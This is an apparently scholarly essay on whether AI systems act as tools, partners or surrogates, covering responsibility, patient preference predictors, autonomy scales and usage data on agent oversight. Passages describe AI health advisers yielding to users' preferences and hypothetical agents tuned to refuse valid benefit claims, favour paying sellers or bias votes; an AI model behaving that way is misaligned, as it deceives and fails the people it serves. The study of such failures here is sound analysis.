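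Two crashes in 2016 show why Nyholm does not always hold the same person responsible. After one of its cars hit a bus in California, Google accepted "some responsibility". After a fatal crash involving a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm asks who was supervising the car, who could stop it, whose preferences it followed, who could best observe it and who broadly understood how it worked. In the benefit claim, the official may be able to stop a single letter, but only the company can change how the system reads physiotherapy notes.

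Critics object that supervision is not the same as acting together. A police dog's handler can call it off, but he is responsible for the dog because he uses it, whether or not they share an intention. Breeders, trainers and handlers all have duties of care, and similar duties could apply to those who build and use AI. This objection succeeds against Nyholm's description but not against his main conclusion, since people remain responsible on both accounts.

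Nyholm's notion of collaboration is also broader than partnership as defined here. It could even cover a surrogate that refuses the roofer by itself, as long as the agency sets the surrogate's goals and can switch it off. He limits his analysis to technology that people can control and update, and accepts that genuine responsibility gaps could arise if they lost that control.

A pair of one human and one machine may be too small a unit. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, describe automated healthcare as a network in which medical staff, patients, instruments and learning systems depend on one another. Including patients is useful because the official and the system could work together perfectly while the roofer, who knows best how long he can sit, has no part in the exchange.

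### Should anyone call a machine a teammate?

Defenders of the word "teammate" think it directs designers' attention to things they would otherwise neglect, such as whether a machine signals that it is about to stop. They also deny that a teammate needs a human mind. A contributor to a specialist discussion at the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reports that these defenders often point to search-and-rescue teams of humans and dogs.

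People easily accept the idea of a computer as a partner. In *Can computers be teammates?*, a laboratory experiment with 56 subjects, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) found that those who were told they were interdependent with a computer came to see it as part of their team. This shows that an instruction can create a feeling of partnership, but not that the feeling is justified.

Clifford Nass later became sceptical, concluding with Victoria Groom that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect it to fill a human role, and that people react badly when it cannot. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, quotes this conclusion with approval and adds that designers who copy human teams overlook what computers do best. For example, one team built a rescue robot that described what it saw in text messages, although its operators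 would have learned more, and faster, from a photograph.

Shneiderman's other main objection is that the language of partnership obscures the fact that computers are not legally or morally accountable. He prefers "tele-bots" for devices under human control and "supertools" for technology that greatly extends what people can do. His examples include the da Vinci surgical robot, whose maker insists that the surgeon performs the operation. He notes that the US Air Force changed its term for drones from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" vehicles to make clear who was responsible. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI*, he looks forward to "greater human control of ever-increasing automation", so he is not asking for simpler machines.

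Among the critics, Groom and Nass expect disappointed people to reject the machine, while Shneiderman also cites a warning that emotional attachment leads people to misuse it. An official could make both mistakes, first accepting the system's advice too readily and then, after it fails her, ignoring its sound warnings. Shneiderman's examples show that designs can be good without the metaphor, but they do not show that the metaphor usually produces bad designs. He does not object to users calling their computers teammates, since his concern is with designers.

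Designers can keep the requirements that Klein and colleagues drew from teamwork without calling the system a teammate. An engineer can test directly whether the official can predict, correct and redirect the system. The case against the term is stronger when an agency deals with the public. A letter telling the roofer that "our human-AI team" has refused his claim would leave him unsure whether anyone had read his file and whom he should ask to reconsider it. The letter should name the official who made the decision or tell him that no official did.

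## AI as a surrogate that decides for someone

If no official decided the roofer's claim, the system that refused it acted as the agency's surrogate. People have long acted for others in this way, as when a lawyer settles a case for a client or a broker sells shares for an investor without asking before each step. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers (2009) use this practice as a model for software, so that people can judge how well a machine does such a job without first deciding whether it has a mind.

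### What software shares with lawyers and brokers

Debates about whether computers could be moral agents usually assume an agent who pursues her own desires from a first-person point of view, within limits set by morality. Johnson and Powers point to a different kind of agency governed by "role morality", the duties people take on with a job. A lawyer, for example, approaches her client's divorce from a third-person point of view. Her own interest is in doing the job properly. If the client wants the house more than the savings, she tries to get him the house, even if she would have taken the money in his place.

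A program can act for a client much as a lawyer does. In both cases the client authorises a range of activities aimed at an outcome he wants, hands over information and expects the agent to stay within certain limits. But a lawyer often has a duty to find out facts her client forgot to mention, whereas a program has only the information that its design and its user provide. A client can also sue a lawyer who is careless or exceeds her authority, but not a program, so legal liability has to fall on people or companies. Johnson and Powers suggest developing standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before putting them to work.

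A surrogate can fail its client by being incompetent or by serving someone else. An incompetent broker misreads an order and buys the wrong shares, while a disloyal one may be skilled but steer clients into a fund that pays her a commission. The benefits system would be incompetent if it misread physiotherapy notes, and disloyal to the agency if the software company had tuned it to refuse valid claims so that it could advertise the savings to other customers. Better technology reduces incompetence but can make disloyalty worse, because a more capable agent is also more useful to whoever it really serves.

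The roofer is not the surrogate's client, so its loyalty to the agency does not guarantee him fair treatment. Johnson and Powers ask how far a surrogate may go for its client, and whether acting for someone else excuses the harm it does. Human roles suggest part of an answer. A lawyer owes more to her client than to the opposing party, but she still may not forge evidence. The agency's lawful purpose also includes paying people who qualify, so a system that saved money by refusing them would not be serving that purpose.

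### Does a surrogate need autonomy?

Johnson and the philosopher Merel Noorman later developed a broader account of what machines can be said to do. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* explains and criticises their three kinds of agency. An artefact has causal agency when it contributes to an outcome together with the people who make and use it. One example is the system that keeps an orbiting spacecraft pointing the right way. A surrogate has what they call "acting for" agency. For example, investors used to telephone a broker to find a buyer for their shares, but now they can enter an order on a trading platform and let software complete the sale.

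Trading software is only analogous to a human broker. It can do a broker's work without thinking the way a broker does, and Johnson and Noorman deny that doing the same work gives it the same moral standing. For example, a traffic light can direct the same cars as a police officer, but only the officer is a moral agent.

The remaining kind of agency is autonomous agency. Johnson and Noorman accept that machines can be autonomous in the engineering sense, but they tie moral autonomy to choosing freely how to act and attribute it only to humans.

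Tollon accepts causal and acting-for agency but objects to both uses of "autonomous". He objects to the engineering sense because developers prepare a system, run it, find a fault, repair it and run it again. The system's performance is the product of this whole cycle, so there is no clear point at which human control stops and the machine's independence begins. This is a good reason not to credit a system with everything it achieves. But a system that waits for an official's approval still has less operational autonomy than one that sends the refusal itself, however developers built the two.

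Tollon's objection to the moral sense of autonomy is stronger, because that sense relies on the same disputed view of free will as Johnson's argument that computers cannot be moral agents. Tollon thinks people should be able to discuss machines without settling the free will debate first, and he wants to keep autonomy separate from responsibility. In his example, a person programs the wrong location into a military drone, which then flies there by itself and kills civilians. The drone acted autonomously, but the error was human. Less demanding accounts of moral autonomy, such as governing oneself or acting free from manipulation, avoid the dispute over free will. A surrogate does not need free will anyway, only a principal, a task and limits.

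### Deciding for a patient who cannot decide

Medicine has surrogates in a more literal sense, because unlike the benefits system, they represent the person their decisions affect. A patient in a coma cannot say whether she wants doctors to restart her heart. If she left no written instructions about future treatment (an advance directive), most American states have doctors turn to a relative, called a surrogate. The relative is supposed to exercise "substituted judgment" by choosing what the patient would have chosen, even if he would choose differently for himself.

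Relatives often wrongly predict what treatment a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report the results of their 2006 systematic review of 16 studies, which included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical scenarios. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a ventilator, and a doctor thinks recovery unlikely. Patients said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 19,526 paired answers to such scenarios, surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

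The average combines scenarios in which surrogates' accuracy differed widely. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the review's accuracy as 79% for questions about the patient's current health but 58% for questions about dementia. The lower figure is more worrying because people usually need a surrogate after their condition has changed. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom the law would appoint.

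Talking about treatment beforehand did not improve surrogates' accuracy either. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they do not know. Some of the remaining error may come from surrogates' own wishes rather than ignorance of their partner's. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

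These figures all come from hypothetical scenarios, because nobody can ask a comatose patient whether a prediction was right. The same limitation applies to any software that might replace or advise the relatives.

### From a simple rule to a personal model

Shalowitz and colleagues compared relatives' predictions with those of a rule about Americans in general, which used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the same cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the comparison used easier scenarios, many of them about familiar treatments and conditions.

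This result led to proposals for a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a formal version in 2014. They proposed surveying many people about their treatment preferences and recording characteristics such as age, education and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

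Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first version to use machine learning in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. The researchers measured accuracy by repeatedly training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth.

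All three models predicted people's answers better than those people's partners did, and the best model was right 70.6% of the time. This comparison is more informative than one with the 68% in the earlier review, because the partners and models made predictions about the same sample. But the test covered only one treatment decision, and the best model was still wrong about roughly three people in ten.

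In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a more individual method called the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model, or train it further, on a smaller body of text from or about the patient. This might include emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and choices between imagined treatments. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to decide, and how strong and certain these preferences were.

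The paper opens with the case of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A demographic predictor might indicate that most young women would refuse it, while a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) might identify evidence in her own writing that she would accept it.

Earp and colleagues set too low a standard for a P4 when they say that it would need to be only somewhat better than surrogates to be useful, because surrogates' accuracy seems to "hover around chance". Surrogates were right 68% of the time in the review they cite, well above the 50% that a coin toss would achieve on a yes-or-no question.

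Evidence for the P4 itself is still thin. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The project's web page, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but does not give the number of participants or define agreement.

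Earp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models simulated 1,052 people after a two-hour interview with each. The simulations matched participants' survey answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Because this figure is relative to people's own consistency, it does not mean that 85% of the answers were right, and it is not directly comparable with 68%. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that those models were given the interview transcript when they answered. A P4 would instead be fine-tuned on years of messages, which might work less well.

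### Whether a correct prediction is the patient's choice

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that even a P4 far more accurate than any relative would not secure the patient's autonomy, because autonomy involves taking part in the decision as well as receiving the "right" treatment. If a stranger ordered dinner for a woman and happened to choose her favourite dish, she would get what she wanted without having chosen it.

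Earp and colleagues answer that a P4 draws on the patient's own recorded words and behaviour, which connects its prediction to values she really held. Annoni finds this inadequate. According to Marchegiani, Annoni thinks a preference has the required authority only if the patient expressed it through an act of self-determination. Writing an advance directive is such an act, but complaining about hospitals in an email normally isn't.

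Annoni is right about the difference, but the same objection applies to relatives. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which requires the patient to make an informed decision herself, from autonomy as authenticity, which requires the decision to fit her preferences. No surrogate, human or artificial, can give a comatose patient sovereignty, but either kind might give her authenticity, so its accuracy in predicting her preferences matters a great deal. Annoni accepts that AI surrogates could also be justified in other ways, for example by honouring a patient's unique identity or easing the burden on her family.

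While a patient is still able to decide, she can also make a prediction more like her own choice. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in an advance directive whether they would want a relative or a predictor to decide for them. A woman who picked the predictor would have delegated the decision, much as Sarah delegated her shopping to John. Earp and colleagues welcome another suggestion, that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. The finished directive would be an act of self-determination in Annoni's sense, and the software would be only a tool.

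### Whether the prediction rests on the right reasons

Other critics object to inferring a patient's wishes from the groups he belongs to. A predictor might recommend withholding antibiotics from a man because 90% of educated men over 50 would refuse them, even though his own reasons may have nothing to do with his age or education. Earp and colleagues designed the P4 to use evidence about the individual, partly to meet this objection.

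Marchegiani argues that the improvement is illusory. If a patient's messages contain clear evidence of what she wanted, doctors and relatives should read that evidence. If they don't, the P4 will fill the gap with patterns from the general text its original model was trained on, so it will again rely on other people's preferences. It would still produce a fluent answer, perhaps in the patient's own style, and her family could not tell whether the answer was based on her messages or on the general text.

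In Marchegiani's example, a car crash has left Alice unconscious and brain-damaged. For most of her life she belonged to a church that condemned withdrawing life support, and she repeated its teaching in hundreds of messages. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she hid this from her family. A fine-tuned model such as the P4 would probably reproduce the view she had expressed most often. Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search system that finds Alice's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with dates and sources. Her family and doctors would then see both the old messages and the doubts. They would also see private conversations that she may never have wanted them to read, and Marchegiani accepts that this is a serious drawback.

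The dilemma leaves out patients who never discussed life support but left many small clues, such as turning down risky operations, valuing independence and dreading hospital stays. A relative could not settle the matter from any one of these clues, but a model might combine them into a reasonable prediction about that particular patient. Experiments are needed to test whether fine-tuned models can do this. Until someone shows that they can, the search system is the safer choice, because families can check what it finds.

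Defenders of the P4 also deny that a surrogate must understand the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues point out that if a man correctly reports what his wife told him she wanted, doctors would not disregard his answer just because he could not explain her reasons. This is persuasive when he is passing on her decision, but less so when he or a machine has to extend her known preferences to a situation she never considered, because her reasons would then help to show whether that situation is like the ones she did consider.

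There is also a dispute about what a predictor should predict. Suppose a patient's morbid fear of needles would have led her to refuse an intravenous drug that she needed to achieve her own goals. Should the software predict her refusal or recommend the drug? Earp and colleagues favor recommending the drug because it fits her deeper values. That is defensible, but the usual accuracy tests measure what people say they would choose, so a system could do well on them and still miss deeper values. Its designers would also need a way to decide which of a patient's wishes to discount as mere fear.

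### What happens to the family

Earp and colleagues want a P4 to inform relatives, not replace them. Used this way, it is a tool. It would become a surrogate only if doctors acted on its prediction without anyone making a fresh judgment, which would be most tempting when a patient has no family. Some ethicists argue that predictors should replace relatives if they prove more accurate and less biased.

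Even an advisory prediction could reduce the family's say in the decision. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues warn in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* that relatives and doctors might become morally or legally obliged to follow an accurate P4 instead of doing what they believe is best for the patient. A daughter who disagreed with the prediction might have to justify going against what looked like her mother's own wishes.

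Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that a family could decline to use the P4 unless the patient had asked for it. They add that a disagreement might reveal that a relative was following their own wishes instead of the patient's. But the option to decline offers limited protection, because once a hospital offers the prediction routinely, refusing to look at it may itself seem suspicious.

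Patients may not value their family's role as much as critics assume. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often do not know what patients want. Some patients also want to spare their families the distress of deciding. These preferences differ between people and cultures, so it is better to ask each patient in advance than to impose one arrangement on everyone.

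When a patient has left little evidence of her preferences, developers might train a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) on her relatives' answers about her. But the relatives might present their own wishes as hers, and language models tend to give way to the person they are talking to. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested AI health advisers on cases in which the speaker changed but the patient's facts and preferences stayed the same. By the fifth turn, advisers had switched their advice in 15.2% of cases when a caregiver expressed no preference, and in 44.7% when the caregiver favoured an inferior option.

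### Loyalty when a company builds the agent

A commercial AI agent raises the problem of loyalty more directly because its developer may profit from what it does. Meta, for example, plans to charge a fee on sales made through Muse. A developer could make an agent disloyal just by training it to maximise completed sales instead of satisfied buyers, even if the agent had no greed of its own.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to find the cheapest washing machine that will last ten years. To be loyal to her, the agent must judge the machines by price and durability, regardless of what sellers pay its developer. Telling her about the payments is necessary but does not protect her much, because she delegated the search to avoid comparing the machines herself. An outside tester could send the agent the same request many times and change only which seller pays. If the agent favored whichever seller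 paid, it would be serving its developer instead of her. Charging the buyer instead of the sellers would remove that conflict, but the agent could still choose badly.

Loyalty also differs from pleasing the principal. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, advisers gave way to patients about as readily as to caregivers, and switches rose from 14.5% to 45.3% when the patient favoured the inferior option. A good broker tells a client that the shares he loves are a bad buy, then follows his lawful instructions if he insists. An agent that praises every choice may keep its users coming back, which serves the developer, but it doesn't give them the help they wanted in judging their options.

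The outcome of a negotiation depends heavily on what the agent reveals. Johnson and Powers ask whether a program can "know" when it is appropriate to give up information about its client, perhaps to a government or a marketing agency. A tenant might tell her agent that she would pay up to $1,800 a month but hopes to pay $1,500. If the landlord learns the higher figure, she loses most of her bargaining power. The risk is greater if the same company supplies both agents. Tollon notes that some legal systems forbid lawyers to represent clients whose interests conflict. A similar rule for software would have to stop the company from sharing either side's information with the other or profiting from a higher rent. It could still let both sides use the same model, since two copies can work from separate files. Loyalty to the tenant would not permit her agent to invent a rival offer, because a surrogate's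 duties to its client do not cancel what people owe to everyone else.

Voting is the hardest of these tasks to delegate. A shareholder in forty companies might instruct an agent to oppose every executive pay rise above inflation. He has made the decision, and the agent applies it. If the agent instead infers from his emails how he would vote, Annoni's objection applies again, because a correct guess about his opinion is not an exercise of his right to vote. The objection is stronger in a public election. A vote has authority because a citizen cast it. If matching her opinion were enough, a government could replace the election with predictions of how people would vote.

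A developer could also have a stake in the result, for example if a ballot proposed regulating its industry. If its agents voted on behalf of a million people, a small bias in how they resolved doubtful cases could change the outcome, yet hardly any of those people would notice anything wrong with their own vote. An agent that helps people vote should therefore explain the options and leave the choice to them.

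## How degrees of machine autonomy are described and measured

An AI agent helping with a ballot could do anything from explaining the options to casting the vote itself. In between, it could recommend a candidate, fill in the form and wait for approval, or submit the form unless the voter objects within an hour. Engineers have ranked arrangements like these by degree of autonomy since the 1970s, first for underwater robots and later for aircraft, cars and AI agents.

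### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from research on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how an operator and a computer could divide control of such a vehicle's sensors and mechanical arms. No robot could yet do the whole job, so the operator would give the computer a short task, watch it and take over when necessary. In one system then under development, an operator who decided to remove a nut could press a button to have a robot arm unscrew it. After each half-turn the arm pulled on the nut, and the computer used the resistance to decide whether the nut was off or needed another turn.

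The ten levels are usually quoted in the wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
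6. It gives the person a limited time to object before it acts.
7. It acts and then has to tell the person.
8. It acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The official handling the roofer's claim is working at level 4 if the system recommends a refusal and she writes the letter herself. She is at level 5 if her approval sends the letter, and at level 6 if the letter goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it. The step from 5 to 6 matters because it changes what happens if she does nothing. If she is ill for a week and nobody covers for her, every claim waits at level 5, but at level 6 some claimants receive refusals that no official has read.

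The levels measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 describe the advice a person gets, levels 5 and 6 describe her power to consent or object, and levels 7 to 9 describe what she learns afterwards. The order is reasonable, but the distances between levels have no meaning, so a system at level 8 is not twice as autonomous as one at level 4. Official guidance has still used ranked levels. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, sets out levels of automation from high to low.

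### A separate level for each function

A system can do nearly all of one kind of work and almost none of another. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore assigned separate levels of automation to four functions, which are gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The system might fetch and condense the roofer's hospital letters without help, leave the decision to the official, and then post whichever decision letter she chose. Its automation would be high for three functions and low for selection. A single overall number would not show the low level for selection, which is probably the function the roofer cares about most.

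Separate levels for each stage also help to locate mistakes. If the summary omits the physiotherapist's remark about sitting, the mistake is in the analysis, even though a person selected the outcome. A rule that a human must make the decision covers only selection, so an agency could obey it while software supplies everything the official knows about the claim.

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They warned that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. An earlier experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), compared ways of dividing a control task between people and a system while conditions kept changing. Performance was significantly worse when people and the system generated options jointly than when either did so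 alone. When the system selected among the options, people had less work and a better grasp of the situation, but performance improved only slightly. Designers therefore can't assume that each added step of automation will slightly increase every benefit and drawback. The experiment covered only one kind of task, so it does not show which arrangement would suit a benefits office.

### What the user still does

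Feng and colleagues rank AI agents by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for her preferences, and she can pause it or request changes but may have no way to do the work herself. At level 4 she is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or needs permission for a consequential step. At level 5 she is an observer, who can read the agent's log and switch it off but cannot redirect it.

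Consultants and approvers are easy to confuse because the agent asks both of them questions. An agent writing a report might ask a consultant what she wants the report to do, whereas it would ask an approver to accept or reject a bullet-pointed format it had already chosen. An official who only accepts or rejects a draft refusal similarly has little chance to raise a point the draft left out.

Feng and colleagues allow a user to be another program, so level 4 does not guarantee that a person approves anything. Anyone using the scale to protect claimants would have to specify that the approver must be a person.

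Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level, partly to support "autonomy certificates" that would cap that level. In an "assisted evaluation", a tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a group of tasks without help. An agent that passes is at level 5. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks while granting or refusing approvals, then offers advice as well, and keeps adding help until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

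This procedure fits poorly with their view that autonomy is separate from capability, because an agent can also fail through lack of skill. The script that rejects unsigned forms runs unsupervised, but the procedure would never place it at level 5 because it would fail any serious test of judging disability claims. To learn how much autonomy a system has in a particular office, a tester would also need to examine its permissions and its record of past decisions.

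The table places the three versions of the roofer's claim on each scale.

| Role in the benefit claim | Ten levels | Four functions | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool:** the system summarises the file and the official decides | Between 1 and 2, or 4 if it also recommends an outcome | High for analysis, low for selection | Operator |
| **Partner:** the official and the system assess the claim and correct each other | Nearest to 4 or 5 | Shared analysis and selection | Collaborator |
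| **Surrogate:** the system sends the letter and the official sees the claim only on appeal | 8 | High for all four | Observer, or approver if the system stops when it is stuck |

Some of these placements are awkward. A summary helps but offers no options, so it falls between the lowest two of the ten levels. Partnership fits worse, since none of the ten levels describes two assessors who revise their views in response to each other. Feng and colleagues' collaborator role comes closer, though a collaborator and an agent could split the work and never discuss the result. A system that grants claims by itself but sends proposed refusals to an official would need two rows.

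### Why a single ladder misleads

People can mistake a higher level of autonomy for a sign of a better machine. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, trace part of this confusion to two meanings of "autonomy". One is self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to do a task without help. The other is self-directedness, its freedom from outside control, which is close to operational autonomy.

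People over-trust a machine when they give it more freedom than its abilities justify, and they under-use it when they give it less. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, could have done more by themselves, but NASA had a large team of engineers direct them in detail because a failure would have been so expensive. Even a capable machine with suitable freedom can cause trouble if the people around it cannot tell what it is doing or will do next.

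Bradshaw and colleagues also describe autonomy as an idealised account of how a machine, its work and its situation interact, rather than as a property of the machine alone. A thermostat can control a house's heating without supervision, but it would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. With the same settings, the benefits system might likewise handle back injuries well but perform badly on a rare illness that hardly appears in its training data. Autonomy is therefore only partly a design decision, because a developer can decide how much freedom the system has but not whether that freedom will suit every claim.

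Bradshaw and colleagues cite a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, that unanimously found definitions of levels of autonomy irrelevant to the military's real problems and recommended that the department stop debating them. A mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and control of each can pass between people and computers as conditions change. A drone might steer itself while a person chooses what its camera looks at, so no single level of autonomy describes the drone.

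Other objections concern the ordering of the levels. It is not always clear which of two arrangements ranks higher, and ranking who does what gives designers little help with teamwork between people and machines. A scale on which more automation always means less human control also cannot represent Shneiderman's aim of increasing both.

These objections apply most to treating the levels as a plan for technical progress, with each generation of machines expected to reach a higher level, and less to using them to describe how a particular kind of decision is made. If the roofer appeals, his lawyer has good reason to ask whether an official approved the refusal or merely failed to veto it, and the ten levels clearly distinguish the two. The answer is informative as long as it concerns one function, one type of claim and one period.

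### Autonomy and impact

Even a precise level of autonomy reveals little about how much harm a system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. They adapt their autonomy levels from those for self-driving cars, and add:

- **Efficacy:** how far the agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people.
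- **Goal complexity:** how far the agent can break a goal into parts and balance them against one another.
- **Generality:** how wide a range of tasks it can do.

They illustrate the ratings with four systems, all of them older than today's leading models.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
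| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo, a self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo could affect only a game, while Claude could operate a computer. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would treat them alike. The ratings also apply to a system in a particular setting, so they change when someone adds tools or permissions. Letting the benefits system send letters as well as write them would raise its efficacy without making it better at reading medical files.

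Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's efficacy by combining its degree of control with the type of environment it acts in. They rate limited control over physical objects as highly as intermediate control exercised through people, because physical effects can be harder to undo. The benefits system shows a gap in this method. A refusal that automatically stops a payment needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object, yet the roofer can lose his home as a result. They present the method as a rough guide and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, which would help close the gap.

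### How much autonomy people give agents

The scales describe possible arrangements, but only records of use can show which ones people choose. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, drew on sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single use of another program, such as opening a file or sending a message.

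People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, while people with around 10 sessions did so in 5%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and the product's default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each action. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced. If Anthropic's explanation is right, these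 users do not fit neatly into Feng and colleagues' levels, because they leave the agent alone for longer than a collaborator would but, unlike an observer, can redirect it.

The study also measured how long the agent worked before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026, though the figure later fell somewhat as the number of users grew. It did not jump when new models were released, so better models alone probably did not cause the rise. This supports the distinction between autonomy and capability, although time is a crude measure of either because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

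Anthropic infers that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence is that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These were programming tasks at the company that built the agent, and programmers can often test a result by running it, whereas an official cannot test a decision to refuse a request that way.

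The agent's own behaviour affects these figures too. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as the joint result of the model, the user and the product's design, which agrees with Bradshaw and colleagues' view that autonomy does not belong to a machine alone.

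Anthropic had Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The two scores often differed. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while agents that ran automatic checks on computer systems averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Claude judged that 73% of calls had a human involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

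The 0.8% is less reassuring than it looks because it amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample and counts actions instead of decisions. Suppose that, for each claim, the benefits system made 199 calls to open and search documents and one to send a refusal letter. Even if the letter counted as irreversible, only 0.5% of its calls would be irreversible, although every claim ended with an irreversible action.

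The 73% figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. But Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the agent's work later, which would mean more involvement than the records show. It also could not always distinguish real actions from tests. The data come from a single provider, almost half the calls were for software engineering, and privacy rules kept researchers from checking Claude's classifications against the customer records.

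The default that shaped the February results has since changed. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several paid plans would use an automated check instead of user approval. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. In October Anthropic said it would extend this default to most Claude apps. A high rate of unattended work may therefore now reflect the default as much as users' growing trust.

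Newer figures in the announcement show that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. When Claude Code did ask for permission, users approved 97% of individual actions but rejected 39% of plans. The term "approver" therefore covers both someone who takes part in the work by rejecting two plans in five and someone who may be approving nearly every action out of habit. Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product, so independent confirmation would make them more convincing.

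Figures from different companies are hard to compare. Cursor, which makes another coding tool with an automated check, reports that the software interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats that use the check. Anthropic's similar figure of 9% is the share of turns in which the user interrupts the software. A benefits agency would need to count decisions instead, recording for each type of claim how many refusals it sent before any official had opened the file.

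## Whether people, machines or both together decide better

Counting its unread refusals would not tell an agency whether officials would have decided those claims better. Suppose that, working alone, officials get 120 of every 1,000 claims wrong and the system gets 80 wrong. If the agency kept its officials, 40 more people in every 1,000 would get the wrong decision, and some of them would lose income the law entitles them to. This is the accuracy argument for delegation. Someone could reject it for reasons unrelated to error rates, but anyone who wants officials to decide because people judge better has to answer contrary evidence going back almost a century.

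### Clinical and statistical prediction

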